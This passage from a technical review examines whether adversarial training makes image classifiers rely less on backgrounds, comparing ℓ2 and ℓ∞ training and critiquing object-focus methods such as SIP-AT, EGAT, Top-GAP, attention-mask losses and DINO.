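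In their appendix, Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the variety of images in Salient ImageNet-1M weakens the correlation between background and label. A weaker correlation could also produce a difference between the norms, because it would reduce reliance on spurious features under ℓ2 but could eliminate that reliance under ℓ∞. To test the role of scale, researchers could train one ℓ∞ network with the 1,000 labels and another on the same photographs with the labels merged into ten broad classes. If the theory is correct, the network with broad labels would rely more on backgrounds.

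### A larger budget without a larger effect

The linear model predicts that reliance on spurious features grows with the budget. But when Moayeri and colleagues compared ResNets trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1 and 3 in the RIVAL10 study, the budget hardly affected relative foreground sensitivity (RFS). Networks trained with either budget had a much lower RFS than standard ones.

This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because the growth in the linear model levels off. Under strong ℓ1 attacks, the spurious share settles at the fraction of features that are spurious, which is 0.6 (3 of 5) in the five-feature model. By then the weights are equal, so they can't be spread further. The share also levels off under ℓ2 attacks. A real network might get close to its own plateau at a budget of 1.

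The larger comparison makes a plateau at 1 less likely, because its reported RFS fell as the ℓ2 budget grew. Its budgets ran from 0.25 to 5, a twentyfold range, compared with a threefold range in the earlier experiment. The earlier experiment is weak evidence against the theory because it tested only two architectures at two budgets, so variation between training runs could easily have hidden a modest trend.

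The ceiling on RFS can make a less accurate network look more reliant on the background than it is. The ResNet-50 with a budget of 1 classified 97.3% of clean RIVAL10 photographs correctly, and the one with a budget of 3 classified 93.8%. If both ignored the background and noise brought their mean accuracy to 0.80, the ceiling alone would give them RFS values of 0.86 and 0.69. The experiment found no such drop. Either the ceiling matters less across the full range of noise levels, or the network with the larger budget relied less on the background, contrary to the theory, and this offset the effect of the ceiling.

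### Whether the norm explains the conflict with Santos and colleagues

Santos and colleagues don't state which norm they used. They do say that they based their settings on Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, who trained networks against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255. Dividing the settings of Wong and colleagues by 0.24, a typical standard deviation for pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, reproduces all three of the numbers that Santos and colleagues list:

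| Setting | Wong and colleagues | Divided by 0.24 | Santos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 8/255 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Step size, FGSM | 10/255 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Step size, PGD | 2/255 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

An ℓ2 budget of 0.13 would also make little sense, because an attacker who spread it evenly over the 27,648 values in an STL-10 photograph could change each one by less than 0.001. It is fairly safe to infer that the attacks were ℓ∞ with a budget of 8/255.

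The two studies therefore very probably used different norms, and the theory explains why ℓ2 training would have the worse effect. This could explain why Santos and colleagues didn't find robust networks moving towards the background, but not why they found them moving towards the object, because adversarial training never reduces reliance on spurious features in the linear model.

The conjecture about scale makes the conflict worse. STL-10 has ten classes, including airplanes, ships and deer, whose usual backgrounds differ about as much as those in RIVAL10. If having few classes gives spurious features a large scale, ℓ∞ training on STL-10 should have increased reliance on the background. The theory also applies more directly to the STL-10 results than to the RIVAL10 results, because Santos and colleagues trained their networks adversarially on the ten classes themselves. Either their maps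 don't show what the networks rely on, or the conjecture is wrong, or the linear model doesn't describe these networks well.

Changing the norm in the noise study probably wouldn't have reversed its result either, since the larger comparison found that RFS on RIVAL10 fell with the budget under ℓ∞ training too. The norm seems to affect how far adversarial training shifts a network towards the background, but the difference between the two scores is the more likely source of the conflict. A fairly easy check would be to compute the map score on RIVAL10 for the twenty public networks in the larger comparison, which cover both norms. If the map score rose with the budget under both norms, the norm could not explain the conflict between the two studies.

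### What a linear model leaves out

Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge two limitations. Their core and spurious features are completely separate, but in a photograph the two can be entangled. Colour, for example, can be a spurious feature even though it also covers the object. They also analyse the average loss over all possible data, not the loss on a limited set of training images.

Another gap is that the model's attacker changes features directly, while a real attacker changes pixels. Consider a feature that is the average of n pixel values. An ℓ2 attack can shift it by at most ε/√n, but an ℓ∞ attack can shift it by the full ε however many values it covers:

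| Feature | Values averaged | Largest shift, ℓ2 budget of 3 | Largest shift, ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a beak, 100 pixels | 300 | 0.173 | 0.016 |
| Brightness of the sky, 10,000 pixels | 30,000 | 0.017 | 0.016 |

The ℓ2 attacker can shift the beak ten times as far as the sky, while the ℓ∞ attacker can shift both equally. ℓ2 training should therefore favour features that cover a large area, and when the object is small, the largest area is the background. When the object fills half the photograph, its overall colour or brightness would be as well protected as the background's. If this explains much of the ℓ2 effect, the gap between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks should be widest for small objects. Fatima and colleagues made images of the same objects at several sizes, which could be used to test this.

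Finally, the linear model's features are fixed, but a deep network learns its own. During adversarial training, it can replace a fragile feature of the bird, such as fine feather texture, with a more robust one, such as the outline, instead of relying on the sky. Gavrikov found that ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training increase the use of shape by about the same amount, a change that a model with fixed features can't represent.

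## Whether adversarial training is enough without telling the network where the object is

The adversarial training objective doesn't specify which pixels belong to the object. If adversarial training is enough to produce object focus, adding this information should change little. A large increase in how much the network relies on the object would show that adversarial training alone was not enough. This has to be tested with a measure of object focus, because accuracy can rise for other reasons. Researchers have tried to add the information in at least two ways, but neither of the papers describing them scores its networks against object masks.

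### Sparing the object from the attack

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, stop the attacker from touching a marked region during training. Their method, SIP-AT, computes an ordinary attack δ with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and then erases part of it:

$$\delta' = \delta \odot (1 - M)$$

M is 1 on the marked pixels and 0 elsewhere. If the attack would have brightened a pixel on the wing and another in the sky, only the sky pixel changes. SIP-AT therefore lets the network keep fragile features on the bird, such as the fine feather patterns that separate similar species, while destroying fragile clues in the background. This favours the bird, but robust background clues, such as a broad blue sky, survive with or without the mask.

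They tested the method on CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, with two kinds of mask. One kind was outlines of the birds drawn by people. The other was synthetic, made from the smallest set of pixels that held half of the total gradient of a robust DenseNet-121. At test time the attacker could change every pixel. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50s, averaged over five training runs, under AutoAttack, which combines four different attacks:

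| Training | No attack | Budget 1/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary adversarial | 34.6% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 4.6% |
| SIP-AT, human masks | 52.3% | 42.7% | 19.6% | 5.0% |
| SIP-AT, synthetic masks | 57.2% | 44.0% | 13.7% | 1.6% |
| PART | 46.7% | 38.0% | 17.5% | 4.2% |
| Friendly adversarial | 53.2% | 44.0% | 20.9% | 5.6% |

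SIP-AT with human masks was almost 18 points more accurate than ordinary adversarial training on unaltered photographs, and it was also more accurate at every attack strength. The last two rows cast doubt on whether this gain came from knowing where the bird is. PART does the opposite of SIP-AT, weakening the attack *outside* the region that matters to the network, and it also beat ordinary adversarial training on most of these measures. It did slightly worse on CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny photographs in 100 classes. Friendly adversarial training uses no map. It trains on the mildest altered image that still fools the network, and it did slightly better than SIP-AT with human masks at every attack strength.

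All three methods weaken the training attack, which alone may account for much of the gain. A good control would be to give each photograph the mask from a different photograph. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain would not depend on the bird's location.

Synthetic masks gave higher accuracy than human ones on unaltered photographs, but lower accuracy under strong attacks. In Redgrave and Czajka's examples, the synthetic masks include objects other than the bird, such as a hummingbird feeder. Including the feeder lets the network keep using fragile clues there, which may explain some of the extra accuracy. The examples are also mild evidence that adversarial training is not enough, because the masks were derived from a robust network's gradient.

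On CIFAR-10, with only synthetic masks, the effect depended on the architecture. A ResNet-18's accuracy improved from 74.4% to 82.3% without an attack and from 28.4% to 35.1% under the strongest attack. A Wide ResNet gained 2 points without an attack but lost 9 under the strongest.

### Guiding the map during adversarial training

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, leave the attack alone and steer the network's Grad-CAM map instead. Their method, EGAT, minimises a sum of four terms:

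$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{egl}} + L_{\text{reg}}$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second penalises the network if an attack changes its predicted probabilities or its map. The third compares the map with a guide map, using cross-entropy. The fourth trains the network on blends of two photographs from the same class and keeps the maps sparse.

The guide map is normally a greyscale copy of the photograph. Chen and colleagues use it as an easily obtained substitute for object masks, since it shows edges and contrast. But bright pixels have high values, so if a dark bird sits against a bright sky, the guide highlights the sky. In this form, EGAT doesn't give the network the object's location.

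The main comparison also lacks a network trained in the ordinary way with PGD. The nearest thing to one is a version of EGAT without the guide term. The researchers compared the two versions on eight sets of photographs, four from general collections and four from wildlife cameras at fixed locations. They measured accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack and "comprehensiveness", which is how far the correct label's probability falls, in percentage points, when the brightest part of the map is removed from the photograph:

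| Photographs | Accuracy under attack, no guide | Accuracy under attack, guide | Comprehensiveness, no guide | Comprehensiveness, guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 97.3% | 98.2% | 3.4 | 9.7 |
| LabelMe | 55.7% | 55.7% | 26.3 | 19.7 |
| SUN09 | 55.2% | 52.2% | 23.5 | 16.4 |
| VOC2007 | 47.6% | 45.2% | 24.8 | 25.7 |
| Location 38 | 54.3% | 54.5% | 63.5 | 62.8 |
| Location 43 | 49.6% | 48.3% | 60.5 | 57.0 |
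| Location 46 | 42.8% | 42.4% | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| Location 100 | 62.4% | 55.3% | 59.7 | 86.5 |

The guide raised comprehensiveness in four of the eight sets and lowered it in the rest. Chen and colleagues conclude that the guide significantly improves interpretability, but they discuss only two examples, Caltech101 and Location 46, and comprehensiveness rose in both. Accuracy on unaltered photographs rose slightly in most sets. These results don't suggest that real location information would be redundant, because a greyscale guide contains so little of it.

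Comprehensiveness measures whether the map highlights pixels that the network depends on, not whether those pixels belong to the object. A network that recognises ships by the water, and whose map highlights the water, would score well. The version without a guide scored better than ordinary training in seven of the eight sets, so adversarial training may make Grad-CAM maps more faithful, although the blending and the penalties on the map could also be responsible.

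One experiment comes closer to a real test. The researchers replaced the greyscale guide with guides labelled by people, and tested the networks on photographs from collections they hadn't trained on. (The table's caption says that they trained on VOC2007, but the figures match those given elsewhere for training on Caltech101.)

| Version of EGAT | LabelMe | SUN09 | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale guide, Grad-CAM | 38.2% | 39.0% | 46.6% |
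| Human-labelled guide, Grad-CAM | 40.2% | 45.4% | 56.8% |
| Greyscale guide, SmoothGrad | 40.5% | 44.5% | 50.2% |

Human labels helped on all three datasets, but on two of them, keeping the greyscale guide and switching the map from Grad-CAM to SmoothGrad helped about as much. The labels gave a clear extra benefit only on VOC2007, where they added over 6 points. This suggests that adversarial training had left useful information about location unused, though the figures have no error bars.

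Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that EGAT depends less on the background than ordinary adversarial training does. They bound how far the predicted probabilities f can move when the background changes by Δ and the object stays the same:

$$\|f(x_{\text{test}}) - f(x_{\text{train}})\| \le \|\nabla_{\text{bg}} f\|\,\|\Delta\| + \frac{\kappa}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$$

The first factor is the size of the gradient on the background pixels, and κ limits how quickly the gradient can change from one image to another. The first term dominates for a tiny change to the background, so a dark background in the gradient map suggests that such a change will barely affect the output, but the second term dominates when the whole background is replaced. If the background fills half of a 224 by 224 photograph and each value changes by 0.3, then ‖Δ‖ is about 82 and the second term is about 3,400κ.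 Two lists of probabilities can never differ by more than 1.41 in ℓ2 norm, so the bound is uninformative unless κ is below about 0.0004. The argument depends on EGAT lowering both the background gradient and κ, but the paper measures neither. The bound still helps explain why a dark background in the gradient map doesn't guarantee that a network ignores the background.

### Masks in the attention layers

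A network can learn to focus on objects without adversarial training. In *Learning Object Focused Attention*, Trivedy, Almalki and Latecki (2025) trained vision transformers on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with object masks, and added a loss to some of the attention layers. The loss is the distance between the network's attention weights and a target. For each patch on a dog, the target is equal attention to every patch that touches the dog and none to the rest of the image. The masks are needed only during training.

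The formula in the paper doesn't quite produce this target. It applies a softmax to a row of ones (for patches on the dog) and zeros (for the rest), and a softmax never returns zero. If the dog touches 40 of 196 patches, the formula puts only 41% of the target attention on the dog, compared with 20% for uniform attention. Either the code differs from the description, or the loss pushes attention toward the dog much less strongly than described.

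To test the result, they had an image generator replace the background of each of COCO's 5,000 test photographs with an ocean, a desert, a forest, a meadow and a beach in turn, leaving the objects unaltered. The scores are mean average precision, which suits photographs with several labels:

| Transformer | Training | Original backgrounds | New backgrounds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, pretrained on ImageNet-1k | Labels only | 80.9 | 73.9 | 7.0 |
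| | Labels and masks | 80.8 | 78.6 | 2.2 |
| ViT-Base, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | Labels only | 82.9 | 73.6 | 9.3 |
| | Labels and masks | 83.9 | 81.7 | 2.2 |
| ViT-Large, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | Labels only | 85.9 | 79.0 | 6.9 |
| | Labels and masks | 86.7 | 83.7 | 3.0 |

This is good evidence about how much the networks rely on backgrounds, because the backgrounds were changed and the two kinds of network scored almost the same on the original photographs. The loss fell by more than half in every case when the network was told where the objects were.

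Trivedy and colleagues also shuffled the patches of test photographs. The transformer trained with masks lost a lot of accuracy, while the ordinary one lost almost none, so the masks seem to have made the network depend more on how an object's parts are arranged. Adversarial training with ℓ2 attacks also increases the use of shape, but it seems to increase reliance on the background, which the masks reduced.

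The paper suggests that using shape makes the model more robust to adversarial attacks, but it doesn't test this. It calls the new backgrounds "adversarially corrupted", but nobody searched for the ones that would most harm the model's performance.

### A limit on size, and shuffled pixels

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Top-GAP*, give the network even less information: roughly how large an object is, but not where it is. Most CNNs average their last feature maps over all positions, so a corner of sky counts as much as the bird. Top-GAP first produces one map for each class and then averages only the k highest values in it:

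$$\text{score for class } t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \tilde X_{i,t}$$

Here X̃ contains the map's values in descending order. With k = 256 on a 56 by 56 map, only 8% of the positions affect the score. An ℓ1 penalty pushes the remaining values towards zero.

To measure focus, they attacked the bird and the background separately, changing each pixel value by one level out of 255 in a single step. They then subtracted the attack's success rate on the background from its success rate on the bird. For a ResNet-18, this difference rose from 0.022 with standard training to 0.065 with Top-GAP, and by a similar amount for the two other architectures.

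The small difference for standard networks could mean that they use all pixels equally, as the paper interprets it, or that they are so fragile that they fail under both attacks. Redgrave and Czajka's standard ResNet-50 correctly classified only 0.2% of the same bird photographs at this budget, though under stronger attacks. Dividing the difference by its largest possible value, as relative foreground sensitivity does, would help separate fragility from reliance on the background.

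The Waterbirds images, which have swapped backgrounds, give cleaner evidence. On ordinary bird photographs, the ResNet-18 reached 69.0% with standard training and 68.5% with Top-GAP. On Waterbirds, it reached 46.8% with standard training and 52.0% with Top-GAP. The improvement is modest, and most of the loss from swapping backgrounds remains. Nieradzik and colleagues tried several values of k and reported the best one for each measure, which probably overstates Top-GAP's benefit a little.

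Their maps also overlapped better with the object masks, with an IoU of 0.44 for the ResNet-18 against 0.27 for Grad-CAM on the standard network. Some of this difference may come from resolution, since Grad-CAM's maps had only 7 by 7 cells.

The claim that Top-GAP approaches the robustness of adversarial training is doubtful. On CIFAR-10, a Top-GAP network had 51.7% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack but only 31.3% under 50 steps, so the shorter attack had not found the worst case. Square Attack, which doesn't use the gradient, lowered accuracy to 34.3%. It should not do better than 20-step PGD, which has more information, so the network's gradient is probably an unreliable guide for PGD. Nieradzik and colleagues also state that adversarial training doesn't make networks more interpretable, but they didn't measure the object focus of any robust network.

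The last of these methods supplies no information about the object at all. Malik, Crowder and Mingolla (2023), in *Extreme Image Transformations Facilitate Robust Latent Object Representations*, fine-tuned networks on photographs with shuffled pixels or blocks, on the theory that shuffling breaks the link between an object and its background. They tested a ResNet-50 on Caltech-256 photographs with weak, medium and strong Gaussian noise:

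| Fine-tuning images | Weak noise | Medium noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 74.5% | 47.3% | 6.7% |
| Large blocks rearranged | 73.1% | 45.0% | 7.2% |
| Pixels shuffled within large blocks, probability 0.5 | 73.9% | 69.9% | 46.7% |
| Pixels shuffled across the image, probability 0.5 | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.0% |

The results don't fit the theory well. Rearranging large blocks moves parts of the object away from their background, but it gave almost no benefit. Shuffling individual pixels helped greatly, whether or not the pixels stayed in their own block. Shuffled pixels look much like noise, so the networks may have just learned to cope with noise. The paper describes Gaussian noise as an adversarial attack, but the noise is random and not designed to fool the network. Its evidence that the networks focus on the object consists of saliency maps, with no score to measure that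 focus.

### Object maps without labels, masks or attacks

DINO trains a transformer on photographs alone. A "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" network when the two receive different crops of the same photograph. The attention maps of such models often follow the outlines of objects, although their training includes no object labels.

In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) scored these maps against object masks for 4,276 ImageNet photographs. They averaged the class token's attention over all heads in the last layer and counted every patch above the mean as foreground. A large transformer trained with DINOv2, a later version of the method, reached a mean IoU of 63.7%. A smaller one reached 68.3%, so larger networks don't necessarily have better maps. Most of the large model's heads concentrated on the middle of the image on average,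 which alone would probably produce a fair score on ImageNet.

Nozawa and colleagues then added two losses, using a random box in each photograph. For the first, the teacher receives only the contents of the box, while the student receives the whole photograph but uses only the heads that attend most to the box. The loss trains the student to match the teacher's output. The second loss does the same for everything outside the box. Together, the losses made different heads specialise in different parts of the image and raised the large model's mean IoU to 67.3%. Although the object maps improved, the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the model's features fell slightly, from 82.6% to 81.8%.

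The class token's map may also be the wrong place to look for object-centric activations. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* reports that these maps often contain spurious activations because the class token summarises the whole image. It also finds that similarities between patches carry information about objects in many heads and layers, not just the last layer. Grouping the heads by these similarities and selecting the group that separates objects improved object discovery by 3.6 to 12.4 points, with no further training.

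Croce and Hein found that a robust transformer's class-token maps highlight objects, while a standard transformer's are sparse. But the standard model may hold the same information in its patch similarities. If so, adversarial training would have changed only where that information shows up.

Nozawa and colleagues compared the maps of DINOv2 with those of transformers trained on labels and on captions, but didn't include a robust model. Their IoU score needs no attacks or new training, so it would take little compute to apply it to Croce and Hein's standard and robust DeiT-S and to a DINO model of the same size. Fitting a new final layer to each of these three models and testing them on COCO photographs with generated backgrounds would show whether the model with the best maps also relies least on the background.
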